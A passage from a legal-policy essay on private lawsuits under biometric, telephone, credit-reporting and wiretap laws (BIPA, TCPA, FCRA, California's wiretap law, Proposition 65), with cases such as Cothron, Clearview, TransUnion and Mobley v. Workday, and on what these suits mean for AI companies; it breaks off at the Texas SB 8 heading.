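- not pass them to anyone else without consent, with a few exceptions such as a warrant
- protect them with reasonable care

"Any person aggrieved by a violation" can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. Plaintiffs can claim their actual losses instead if those are greater. The law also provides for legal fees and injunctions. The legislature was strict because a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint.

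Hardly anyone used the law for its first seven years. The first prominent suits came in 2015, when Facebook users objected to a feature that recognized faces in uploaded photos and suggested whom to tag. It was still unclear whether someone who had lost nothing was "aggrieved" under the law, and in 2017 an Illinois appeals court held that a violation alone was not enough.

### Two rulings that made the law powerful

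In 2014, the Six Flags amusement park near Chicago scanned a 14-year-old boy's thumb for a season pass without giving him or his mother, Stacy Rosenbach, the required written information. She sued on his behalf but did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. It held that losing control over one's biometric data is the injury the legislature meant to prevent, so a plaintiff can sue without waiting for identity theft. A plaintiff who cannot show the concrete harm that federal courts require can still sue in state court.

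The other ruling concerned the deadline for suing. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use the company's computers. She sued in 2018. White Castle argued that her claim arose with her first scan after the law took effect in 2008, which would have made her suit years too late. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a new claim arises with every scan. That made her suit timely, and because the law awarded damages "for each violation," she could also argue that White Castle owed $1,000 or more for each scan.

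White Castle estimated that the claims of up to 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion. At $1,000 per scan, that is 17 million scans, or about 1,790 per employee. An employee who scanned a finger twice on each of 250 shifts a year would reach that number in about three and a half years. At $5,000 per scan, about 360 scans per employee would produce the same total. If the court had counted one violation per person instead of one per scan, the total at $1,000 each would have been $9.5 million.

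The majority did not think the legislature wanted to bankrupt companies. As Chief Judge Brennan recounts in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the majority noted that a plaintiff "may" recover damages under the statute, which suggests that judges can award less, and asked the legislature to clarify the law. But this left no rule for setting damages, so a company deciding whether to go to trial could not know whether a judge would award $10 million or $10 billion.

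### What the suits paid

The only well-known jury verdict under the law came in October 2022, before *Cothron*. Truck drivers had scanned their fingerprints to enter Illinois rail yards run by BNSF Railway. The jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver, and the judge multiplied that number by $5,000 to reach $228 million. In 2023 the judge threw out the award and ordered a new trial on the amount, because *Cothron* had described damages as discretionary. BNSF then settled for $75 million.

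| Defendant | People with claims | Claim at the statutory rate | Settlement | Per person, before legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | About 7 million | $7 billion at $1,000 each | $650 million | About $93 |
| BNSF | 45,600 | $228 million at $5,000 each | $75 million | About $1,640 |
| White Castle | 9,500 | Over $17 billion, counting every scan | About $9.4 million | About $990 |

White Castle's settlement was almost exactly $1,000 per worker, about what it would have owed if the court had counted one violation per worker rather than one per scan. The $17 billion figure frightened businesses and legislators, but it did not bring Cothron's coworkers large payments. It may have helped plaintiffs with weak cases more, by pressing companies to settle.

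The Facebook users' case took almost seven years to produce a payment. Judge James Donato rejected the first settlement because he thought it discounted the statutory damages too heavily and didn't require Facebook to change much. Facebook then added $100 million, according to the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021). Donato also pushed the lawyers to notify people through Facebook itself and to consult a behavioral economist about the claim form. About 22 percent of the class filed claims, compared with 4 to 9 percent in a typical consumer class action, but the other class members received nothing.

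Those who did file were due at least $345, and Engadget's *Facebook issues $397 checks to Illinois residents as part of class-action lawsuit* reports that more than a million people eventually got $397 each. The lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 percent of the fund, well below the one third that class lawyers often request. Few claimants would have hired a lawyer for $397, so without a class action Facebook would probably have paid almost nothing.

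### Clearview AI and payment in shares

Clearview AI copied billions of photos from public websites and used AI to turn the faces into a searchable database. A customer could upload a picture of a stranger and find other photos of that person, often with a name. Lawsuits began in January 2020, after *The New York Times* reported on the company. If 5 million people from Illinois were in the database, damages of $1,000 each would come to $5 billion, about 22 times Clearview's estimated value of $225 million.

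The lawyers therefore negotiated for a share of the business. Under the deal that a trial judge approved in March 2025, the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake, then about $51.75 million, if Clearview went public or was sold. A court-appointed official could instead sell the claim, or demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the approval. According to the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the lawyers would take 39.1 percent of any recovery, leaving the class about $31.5 million at the $51.75 million valuation.

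Each claimant from Illinois would get ten shares of that money, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. Suppose 100,000 people claimed from Illinois, 200,000 from the other three states and 300,000 from the rest of the country. A person in Illinois would receive about $137, a Californian $69 and a Texan $14.

A federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, vacated the approval on July 13, 2026, objecting to how the parties had divided the money. Judge Hamilton explained in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) that every plaintiff who had endorsed the split came from one of the four favored states, so nobody had bargained for the people who would get one share. The ratios might be fair, since Illinois has the strongest law, but the court could not tell. All eight original lead plaintiffs had refused to support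 the settlement, and the lawyers had replaced them with four others, which Hamilton called a potential "red flag."

The court did not object to payment in equity or to the lack of an injunction. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented the objectors, had argued that the deal made victims endorse the activity they had sued over. The group has a point, because a shareholder profits when Clearview scans more faces. But a retired judge who mediated the talks said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions, so the likely alternative was bankruptcy, with other creditors paid first. A right to large fixed sums is worth little against a start-up, and many companies that build risky AI products are start-ups.

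A separate suit under the same law accomplished more. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked an Illinois court only for an injunction, not damages, and in May 2022 Clearview accepted a permanent order that stops it from giving private customers access to the database unless it complies with the Illinois law. The order also required Clearview to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors.

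### One recovery per person

The legislature answered the court's request in *Cothron* with an amendment that took effect on August 2, 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and the person can recover at most once. The same applies to repeated disclosures to one recipient. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release.

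The law's limit on recoveries appears to allow more than one per person. Suppose an employer negligently collects a worker's fingerprint at a time clock for three years without a release, and sends it to a payroll company and a cloud host. The worker could apparently recover $1,000 for the collection and $1,000 for each of the two recipients, or $3,000 in total. The limit also does not mention the law's other duties, such as publishing a retention policy, so plaintiffs can argue for separate sums for breaches of those duties.

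The amendment did not say whether it covers cases already filed. Most federal trial judges and Illinois state courts to consider the question decided that it does not, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay* that it does. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said that Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 per scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million, but under the amendment he can claim $5,000 for all the scans together.

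Illinois applies procedural changes in the law to pending cases, but not substantive ones, and it treats most changes to remedies as procedural. The plaintiffs argued that the change was substantive, because *Cothron* had made every scan a violation and the amendment turned a thousand violations into one. Brennan replied that *Cothron* had decided only when a claim arises, and that the legislature had changed only the section on what a plaintiff can recover, not the company's duties. His strongest point is that the state court had already described damages as discretionary, so Clay never had a definite right to $7.5 million.

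*Clay* is a federal court's prediction of how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and state judges do not have to follow it. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the question. The firm also warned companies that smaller damages may keep cases out of federal court, which generally requires more than $75,000 at stake in an individual suit under state law. *Clay* may therefore help some plaintiffs by sending their cases to state judges, who can reject its prediction.

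It is unclear whether the amendment has reduced the number of suits. Lawyers expect *Clay* to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). That should matter most for employers, whose workers scan a finger several times a day, and it matters much less for a product with millions of users. Apple faces a class action worth up to $32.5 billion over face scans in its Photos app, according to Young's *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (2026). That sum equals a single payment of $5,000 to each of 6.5 million people. In October, a federal judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial, according to Holland's *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* (2026).

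California's chatbot law also awards damages per violation without defining "violation." Simple wording from the Illinois amendment could fix that. A legislature also worried about cases like Apple's would need to cap total damages, perhaps based on the company's revenue.

### Texas and the attorney general

Texas has had a similar law since 2009. It requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing their biometric data for a commercial purpose. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, five times the highest sum in Illinois. But only the attorney general can sue, and none did until February 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the same photo-tagging feature. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. In 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle several privacy claims, including one over biometric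 data.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Suit over Facebook's photo tagging | 2015 | 2022 |
| Time from the law to that suit | 7 years | 13 years |
| Time from suit to agreed settlement | About 5 years | About 2½ years |
| Amount | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Amount per resident of the state | About $50 | About $45 |
| Who received it | Users who filed claims, and their lawyers | The state |

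Private plaintiffs in Illinois sued Facebook much earlier than the Texas attorney general did, but the Texas case took less time. Texas collected more than twice as much money, but it has well over twice as many people, so the amounts per resident are close. Texans whose faces Facebook had scanned received no payment. They may benefit from how the state spends the money, though that is poor compensation for anyone who regards the scan as a personal wrong. Texas also hired private law firms for the case, so public enforcement does not necessarily avoid large legal bills.

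The two states also differed in which companies risked being sued. Texas won its large recoveries from two of the world's richest companies. Plaintiffs in Illinois sued those companies too, but also a tanning chain, a hamburger chain and many ordinary employers with fingerprint time clocks. Supporters of private suits are right that Illinois enforced its law against all kinds of companies, but critics are also right that many of those employers harmed nobody and merely failed to hand out a form.

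Two states are too few to show whether private lawsuits or enforcement by an attorney general works better in general. The Texas case was not independent of the Illinois one, since by 2022 Meta had already paid $650 million over the same feature and Paxton knew that it would settle. Without the Illinois plaintiffs, Texas might have sued later or never. Paxton was also unusually willing to sue technology companies, and a different attorney general might have left the law unused for another decade. Texas law also sets larger penalties, which may explain part of the difference between the settlements.

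### Changed products and withdrawn ones

Facebook made face recognition optional in 2019 in response to the suit and other privacy concerns, according to JURIST's *Facebook settles landmark privacy class action suit for $650M* (2021). In the settlement, it agreed to turn the setting off for everyone who had not opted in, and a product manager testified that this would apply worldwide. It also agreed to delete class members' stored face templates unless they expressly consented to Facebook keeping them. In November 2021, Meta shut down the whole system and said it would delete more than a billion templates.

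The Illinois suit deserves some of the credit, but federal regulators and European privacy rules were also pressing Facebook. The Texas suit cannot have caused the shutdown, because Paxton filed it three months later. The prospect of a Texas suit could have influenced Meta earlier, but thirteen years without a case would have given the company little reason to expect one.

Employers could often comply without changing their machines. The law lets them require workers to sign a release as a condition of employment, so a worker who objects to a fingerprint clock may have to choose between signing and finding another job. When lawsuits lead employers to hand out consent forms, workers learn what is happening to their data, but this does much less to protect a worker who already knew and had no choice.

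Other companies kept products or features out of Illinois. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo there, because the dog uses a camera to recognize household members. Google left face recognition out of its Nest doorbells in the state. In May 2022, Meta turned off some face filters for users in Illinois and Texas. It said that the filters did not use face recognition and that it only wanted to avoid meritless suits.

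It is hard to say whether these withdrawals are good or bad. A doorbell that recognizes faces also scans the mail carrier without consent, so the legislature may have wanted to keep it out of Illinois. But losing a filter that adds rabbit ears to a willing user's face protects nobody if Meta described the technology correctly. Meta treated Texas, where only the state can sue, the same way as Illinois, which suggests that private suits are not the only reason companies withdraw products.

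### Companies that supply the technology

In many of these cases, one company made the scanner or software and another used it on people. The railroad BNSF had hired a contractor, Remprex, to run the gates where drivers scanned their fingers, and it argued that Remprex had collected the prints. The judge held that BNSF could be liable for what its contractor did, and the jury found against BNSF. A company that deploys AI may likewise be liable even if it outsources the model.

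Courts have been less consistent about suppliers. In *Bernal v. ADP* (2019), a judge in Chicago dismissed a worker's claim against the company that supplied his employer's time clocks. The judge thought it arguably absurd to expect the supplier to get releases from people it had no direct relationship with. In *Figueroa v. Kronos* (2020), a federal judge let workers sue another time-clock company because they alleged that it had obtained and stored their data itself. He did not find this duty absurd, since the supplier could require its customers to get the releases as a condition of using the clocks. Both companies later settled class actions, ADP for $25 million and Kronos for about $15 million.

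The *Kronos* approach is better because the supplier writes the contract and can put a consent screen on every clock it sells, which is cheaper than relying on thousands of small employers to read the statute. The same is true of a developer that sells access to a facial recognition model.

A supplier that never holds the data has a much stronger defense. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by users of Samsung phones and tablets because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung has their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. The distinction between supplying software and possessing the data it collects will matter for AI, because a developer that runs a voice model on its own servers receives every recording its customers upload, while one that publishes the model for download may never receive any.

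Suppose the young man whose voice the scammer cloned lives in Illinois. He could argue that the dubbing app captured his voiceprint from the clips without a written release, and claim $1,000 without proving any loss. The app maker would reply that a model can imitate a voice without creating a "voiceprint," which the law does not define. If the developer's servers processed the clips, the young man could sue the developer too. His grandmother, who lost $9,000, would have no claim under this law because nobody scanned her voice.

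## Telephone, credit and wiretap laws: suits over small harms to many people

Plaintiffs have used three older laws much as others have used Illinois's biometric law, to claim fixed sums for violations that often do each person little or no harm. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to make credit bureaus and background-check companies more careful, and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991 to curb automated sales calls. California passed its Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretap law, in 1967. Lawyers now use all three against companies that make or use AI.

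| | Telephone law | Credit reporting law | California wiretap law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical violation | A call in an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent | A careless error in a report, or a missing notice | Secretly listening to or recording a private conversation |
| Sum | $500 a call, up to $1,500 if willful | $100 to $1,000 if willful, plus possible punitive damages; otherwise actual losses | $5,000 a violation, or three times actual losses if greater |
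| Plaintiff's legal fees | No | Yes | Not in the section that creates the right to sue |
| Recent suits | 1,394 in January–May 2026 | 4,414 in January–May 2026 | About 4,000 by mid-2026, by a business group's count |

The first two counts are sums of monthly figures from the data company WebRecon. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) reports that telephone suits rose by 29.6 percent and credit reporting suits by 42.8 percent compared with the same five months of 2025.

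In 2025, 76.4 percent of telephone suits were proposed class actions, compared with 1.3 percent of credit reporting suits, according to TCPAWorld (2025), a defense firm's blog. The rules on legal fees probably explain part of the difference. Someone with a $500 telephone claim has to pay her own lawyer even if she wins, so suing outside a class action is seldom worth the money. But someone whose credit report lists a stranger's debts may have lost a mortgage, and the company pays her lawyer if she wins.

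### The people TransUnion flagged as possible terrorists

In 2011, a California dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car, and a salesman told him it was because he was "on a terrorist list." The dealer had bought his credit report from TransUnion, which checked people against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion compared only first and last names. *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that if a Joe Smith was on the list, TransUnion flagged every Joe Smith. The refusal embarrassed Ramirez in front of his family, and he canceled a vacation because of the alert, according to Class Defense Blog.

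Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others whom TransUnion had flagged. He claimed that the company had not taken reasonable care to ensure accuracy. He also objected that, when he asked for his file, TransUnion sent a copy that left out the alert, then a separate letter that mentioned the alert but not his right to dispute it. A jury awarded each class member $984 in statutory damages and $6,353 in punitive damages, or about $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

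In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that most of the class had no standing. TransUnion had sent potential creditors the reports of only 1,853 members, who had suffered a harm to their reputations much like defamation, as Goodwin (2021) explains. The other 6,332 had a false alert in their files that no creditor had seen. Justice Kavanaugh compared such an alert to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. He wrote that a risk of future harm might justify an injunction but not, by itself, damages. At the amount per member that the appeals court had allowed, the ruling cut the award to about $9 million.

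The comparison with a desk drawer is poor because TransUnion sells what is in its files. In the seven months the case covered, it sent out the reports of 23 percent of the class. But the majority's approach does separate people whom the mistake had already hurt from people who never knew of it.

The claim about the letters matters more for AI laws. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) notes that the rules on these letters exist so that people can correct errors before lenders see them. The Court still held that only Ramirez could sue over the letters, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened them or would have acted differently if the letters had been correct.

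### Missing AI notices and unpublished safety plans

Suppose a state law lets each user collect $1,000 from a company whose chatbot fails to tell them it is software. After *TransUnion*, a user could sue in federal court if he had sent the chatbot $300 because he thought it was a person, but not if he had known all along that it was a chatbot.

It is less clear whether people could sue over an unpublished safety plan. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they could not get information that they said a law required a lobbying group to disclose. A plaintiff could argue that a missing safety plan is the same kind of injury. The Court distinguished *Akins* in *TransUnion* partly because the class members had received their information, only in the wrong form, but it also said that they had identified no "downstream consequences" of the error.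 A hospital choosing between two models might be able to show that it needed the plan, but most members of the public could not.

These cases can still go to state courts, where Article III does not apply. Justice Thomas warned in dissent that TransUnion's victory might be "pyrrhic" for this reason. A company that wants to move such a case to federal court has to show that the plaintiff suffered a concrete injury, even though it will want to deny that injury later. If it can't show one, the federal judge sends the case back to state court.

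Some state courts, like federal courts, require a concrete injury. The convenience store chain Circle K hired James Limon after giving him a background-check form that allegedly broke the credit reporting law. A federal judge dismissed his case for lack of standing, so he sued again in state court. In *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), a California appeals court held that he needed a concrete injury there as well. The Illinois Supreme Court took a similar view in *Fausett v. Walgreen* (2025), a case about card numbers on a receipt, although it had let Stacy Rosenbach sue over her son's thumbprint. The cases differed because Illinois's biometric law specifies who can sue, while the federal credit law is less explicit. A legislature that wants to let people sue without a loss should therefore write that into the statute, as California did in its wiretap law. California's chatbot law instead requires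 an "injury in fact."

### Who gets the money

The best data on consumer class actions come from the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), which examined 149 settlements from seven companies that administer them. Where people had to file a claim to be paid, the median settlement drew claims from 9 percent of those notified. Of all the people notified across these settlements, only 4 percent filed claims, because the largest settlements had the lowest rates. The rate was about 10 percent for mailed packets with a claim form, 6 percent for postcards and 3 percent for emails. In a separate experiment, fewer than half of the participants understood that the email they were reading was about a settlement or a refund.

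Administrators approved 86 percent of claims, and people cashed 77 percent of the checks. So of 1,000 people notified, roughly 40 would file a claim, 34 would get a check and 26 would cash it. When the FTC wins money itself and has a list of customers, it mails checks without asking for claims, and 67 percent of recipients cash them. Public Citizen concludes that settlements should pay people directly whenever possible. AI companies usually have the records to do this, since a chatbot's operator knows who its subscribers are and what they paid.

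A low claim rate matters most when the company keeps the unclaimed money. That kind of settlement can pay the lawyers more than their clients. In *Pearson v. NBTY* (2014), a case about the labels on joint supplements, a federal appeals court rejected a settlement that would have paid $1.93 million to the lawyers and a total of $865,284 to the 30,245 people who filed claims. When claimants instead split a fixed fund, as in the Facebook settlement in Illinois, each receives more if fewer people file.

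That result is worse than usual. Brian Fitzpatrick's *An Empirical Study of Class Action Settlements and Their Fee Awards* (2010) covered 688 federal settlements from 2006 and 2007 and found that lawyers received about 15 percent of the $33 billion involved. The typical percentage award was about 25 percent, but judges gave smaller shares in the largest cases. His figures use each settlement's stated value, so lawyers' fees were higher relative to the money people actually received.

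Repeat plaintiffs are mainly a problem under California's wiretap law. A section added in 2015 restricts "pen registers," devices that record which numbers a phone dials but not what anyone says. Lawyers argued that website software is also a pen register when it passes a visitor's internet address to an advertising company. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026) reports that the business group behind a reform bill counted about 600 suits under the wiretap law in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later. Fenwick adds that plaintiffs' firms have also filed thousands of arbitrations.

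The same group described a Los Angeles lawyer who pursued about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in every case was another lawyer, who was not a customer of any of the companies. If each company had paid $3,000 to settle, the two lawyers would have collected $120,000 for nearly identical letters. The group had an interest in choosing the worst examples, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also called the pen register section a "poster child for abusive lawsuits."

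Governor Newsom signed the bill, SB 690, on September 30, 2026. It ends private pen register suits over websites and apps and applies retroactively to the two years before it takes effect, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can now bring such cases against businesses. Ortiz (2026), in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law*, points out that the change protects large technology companies as well as small businesses such as plumbers. A limit based on company size would have protected only the small businesses.

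### AI companies as callers and eavesdroppers

The telephone law may apply to the scammer who cloned a young man's voice. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the law, though courts do not have to follow that ruling. If the grandmother took the call on a cell phone, the scammer could owe her $500 to $1,500 on top of the $9,000. But the law applies to whoever makes the call, and that would not normally be the app maker or the developer.

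Wiretap suits bear more directly on developers. California's main wiretapping section forbids outsiders to listen in on a conversation, but it does not treat a participant as an eavesdropper. Suppose a woman phones a pizza chain and another company's AI system takes her order. The chain is a participant, but the AI company may be an outsider, or its system may count only as a tool the chain uses, like a tape recorder.

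Courts have used two tests to decide whether a software vendor is an outsider or an extension of its customer. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge treated a vendor as an extension of its customer because it did not use the data for itself. Under *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a vendor is an outsider if it can use the data for its own benefit, even if it never does.

The capability test has helped plaintiffs in several AI cases. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to Verizon, Hulu and other companies reached a virtual agent supplied by Google (Frost Brown Todd, *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws*). Google said that its contracts barred it from using the calls without its customers' permission and that it had not done so. According to Jones Walker, the judge let the case continue because Google could allegedly use the calls to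 improve its models. A Domino's customer won a similar ruling against ConverseNow, whose AI takes pizza orders (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). None of these rulings found that a company had broken the law.

The capability test is too broad, because almost any company that processes a conversation on its own servers could misuse it. But callers cannot know what a vendor does with their voices, so requiring them to prove actual use at the start would end most cases before they could find out. A judge could reasonably assume that a vendor reuses the data unless its contract forbids reuse and the vendor can show it complied.

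Other courts have been less receptive. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a suit over AI that transcribed calls to dental offices. The plaintiff had sued only under the federal wiretap law, which exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) predicts that plaintiffs will therefore prefer states with their own wiretap laws.

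Standing is another obstacle. Aiello (2025), in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, contrasts *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit held that routine tracking on a website had not harmed the visitor. But a conversation is usually more private than a visit to a shop's website, and the judge in *Lisota* found that secretly listening to a call was a concrete harm. The strongest cases may come from medicine, where patients in California allege that AI tools recorded their appointments without consent and then wrote in the patients' notes that they had agreed. SB 690 does not affect these suits, because it does not change the sections on wiretapping and confidential conversations. But Newsom asked the legislature in his signing letter to revisit other parts of the law, according to Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift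 to New Theories*.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. The federal laws against job discrimination define an employer to include its "agent" (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*), and Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

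In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue claims of "disparate impact," meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that she rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not recruit candidates for employers. But she thought it plausible that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants, which would make it their agent. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent.

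Applicants who are rejected automatically don't know why, and a single employer's records may cover too few people to reveal a pattern. Suing the vendor solves this problem. Workday has said its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide who choose to join.

Workday argued in January 2026 that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law, and two federal appeals courts have taken the same view, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin refused to dismiss the age claim. In June she also let claims under California law continue, People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports. Workday had argued that California law did not cover its screening of out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs,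 but Lin said the company could be liable for what happened at its California headquarters. She has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Chang proposes deciding whether a vendor is the employer's agent by how much of the decision the employer has handed over. A vendor whose software rejects people before any human sees their files is an agent. A vendor that only recommends candidates is an agent if recruiters almost never overrule it. The publisher of an open-weight model is not an agent, because the employer runs the model itself and has delegated nothing to the publisher. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility between developers and deployers, but it depends on statutes that mention agents and would not help a stranger whom a user defrauds.

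Chang also finds it significant that Lin, California's civil rights regulators and Mobley's lawyers all describe the theory in similar terms, and calls them independent. They are hardly independent, because the regulators finished their rule after Lin's decision and Mobley's lawyers are trying to win in front of her. The California rule matters because it expressly covers agents who use automated systems to make an employer's decisions.

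A private right to sue can also matter when a government changes, as the case shows. In 2025 the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and an executive order told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Mobley's suit continued because the statutes allow him to sue.

Other applicants have sued under the credit reporting law. In January 2026, two job seekers sued Eightfold AI, which ranks candidates for large employers and labels them with terms such as "team player" or "introvert," according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). They say these rankings are consumer reports, so applicants have a right to see them and correct mistakes. If they are right, they do not have to prove discrimination, and a willful violation affecting a million applicants would cost Eightfold at least $100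 million. Eightfold replies that it sells software for employers' internal use and is not a credit reporting agency (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). It is unclear whether a judge has ruled on that argument.

### Do these suits deter?

TransUnion's history suggests that one person's lawsuit may do little to change a company's practices. Sandra Cortez, another car buyer whom TransUnion had wrongly linked to the Treasury list, won a jury verdict years before Ramirez tried to buy a car. In 2010 an appeals court upheld her award, which the trial judge had reduced to $150,000. TransUnion was still matching people by name alone the next year. For a company of its size, a better matching system would probably have cost more than $150,000 but less than a class award of $40 million.

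Some evidence also suggests that companies respond to the wiretap suits. Website operators use cookie banners partly to reduce the risk of a suit, according to Sidley's *California’s SB 690 Clears the Legislature* (2026). But a banner may only get visitors to click "I agree" while the tracking continues, much as Illinois employers kept their fingerprint clocks and handed out consent forms.

The number of suits could be growing because there are more unlawful calls or because more lawyers are looking for them, so the growth does not prove that the laws have failed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection offers the critics better evidence. It says that businesses usually settle pen register claims hastily because the possible liability is so large. A company that settles for that reason pays about the same whether or not it did anything wrong, so it has little reason to behave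 better.

Deterrence also requires a rule that people can follow. A telemarketer can easily learn that it needs consent before it plays a recorded message. Judges were "all over the map" on California's wiretap law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* (2026), so a bakery with a website could not have worked out what the pen register section required. Of the three laws, the case for private suits is strongest under the credit reporting law, because most of those suits are individual and a false report can lead to someone losing a job or a home.

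## Suits by people who were not harmed: Proposition 65, Texas SB 8 and the attempt to halt frontier AI

Citizen suits let people enforce a law even when the violation did not hurt them, for instance when a company fails to publish a required safety plan. They mostly have to be brought in state courts, because federal courts require a concrete injury. California has allowed them over toxic chemicals since the 1980s, and Texas used them in 2021 to stop most abortions. In November 2026, four nonprofits tried to halt the development of more powerful AI by suing under a California law that once allowed citizen suits and still nearly does.

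| | Proposition 65 | Texas SB 8 | California's Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, or anyone after 60 days' notice | Anyone except state and local officials | Public prosecutors, or anyone who lost money or property |
| Money for a private plaintiff | A quarter of the penalty, which can reach $2,500 a day per violation | At least $10,000 per abortion | Only what the defendant took from the plaintiff |
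| Injunction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff's legal fees | Usually, under a separate statute | Yes | Sometimes, under a separate statute |

### Proposition 65 and its warnings

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Anyone who wants to enforce it must first send a notice to the business, the attorney general and local prosecutors. A notice about a missing warning must include a certificate that the sender has consulted an expert. If no prosecutor takes up the case within 60 days, the sender can sue in the public interest.

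The plaintiff must show that the product exposes people to a listed chemical, but the business must prove that the exposure is too small to matter. For a carcinogen, that means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. A company that sold a lunchbox containing lead, without a warning, for 400 days would face a maximum penalty of $1 million for a single continuing violation, and the plaintiff would keep $250,000 of it. Judges can set a much lower penalty, and most cases settle.

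Private enforcers sent more than 4,000 notices in 2023. The attorney general's summary for 2018 lists 829 settlements totaling about $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. About three quarters of the money went to lawyers' fees and costs. A business can pay a settlement of that size without finding out whether its product was dangerous. To limit abuse, the law requires a judge to approve settlements of filed cases and lets the attorney general object.

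Proposition 65 has made some products safer. Gillette removed a suspected carcinogen from its correction fluid, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi changed their caramel coloring after California listed a chemical in it. In 2024, researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, published interviews with people at 32 businesses, and about three quarters said that the law had led their companies to reformulate products. The same group found that levels of BPA, a chemical used in plastics, fell by about 15 percent in Americans' bodies after California listed it, while levels of BPS, a close substitute that was not then listed, rose by about 20 percent. Retailers and other regulators were also pressing companies to drop BPA, so the law was not the only cause of either change.

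Proposition 65 has also produced many useless warnings. A sign costs almost nothing and protects the business from suit, and the law does not penalize warnings about trivial risks, so Californians see these signs in parking garages and hotel lobbies. In 2025 a federal judge held that the state could not constitutionally require cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when food is fried or roasted, because scientists disagree about whether eating it causes cancer in people.

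An AI law modeled on Proposition 65 would work badly if it required a general warning, because every chatbot would soon carry one and nobody would read it. It would work better if it required developers to publish a safety framework, because an outsider can check in five minutes whether they have. Under California's frontier AI law, only the attorney general can enforce that duty. Under Proposition 65's rules, an advocacy group could give notice that a framework was missing, wait 60 days and sue if no official had acted. A developer that published on day 59 would owe nothing in practice, but the public would have the framework.

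### Texas SB 8

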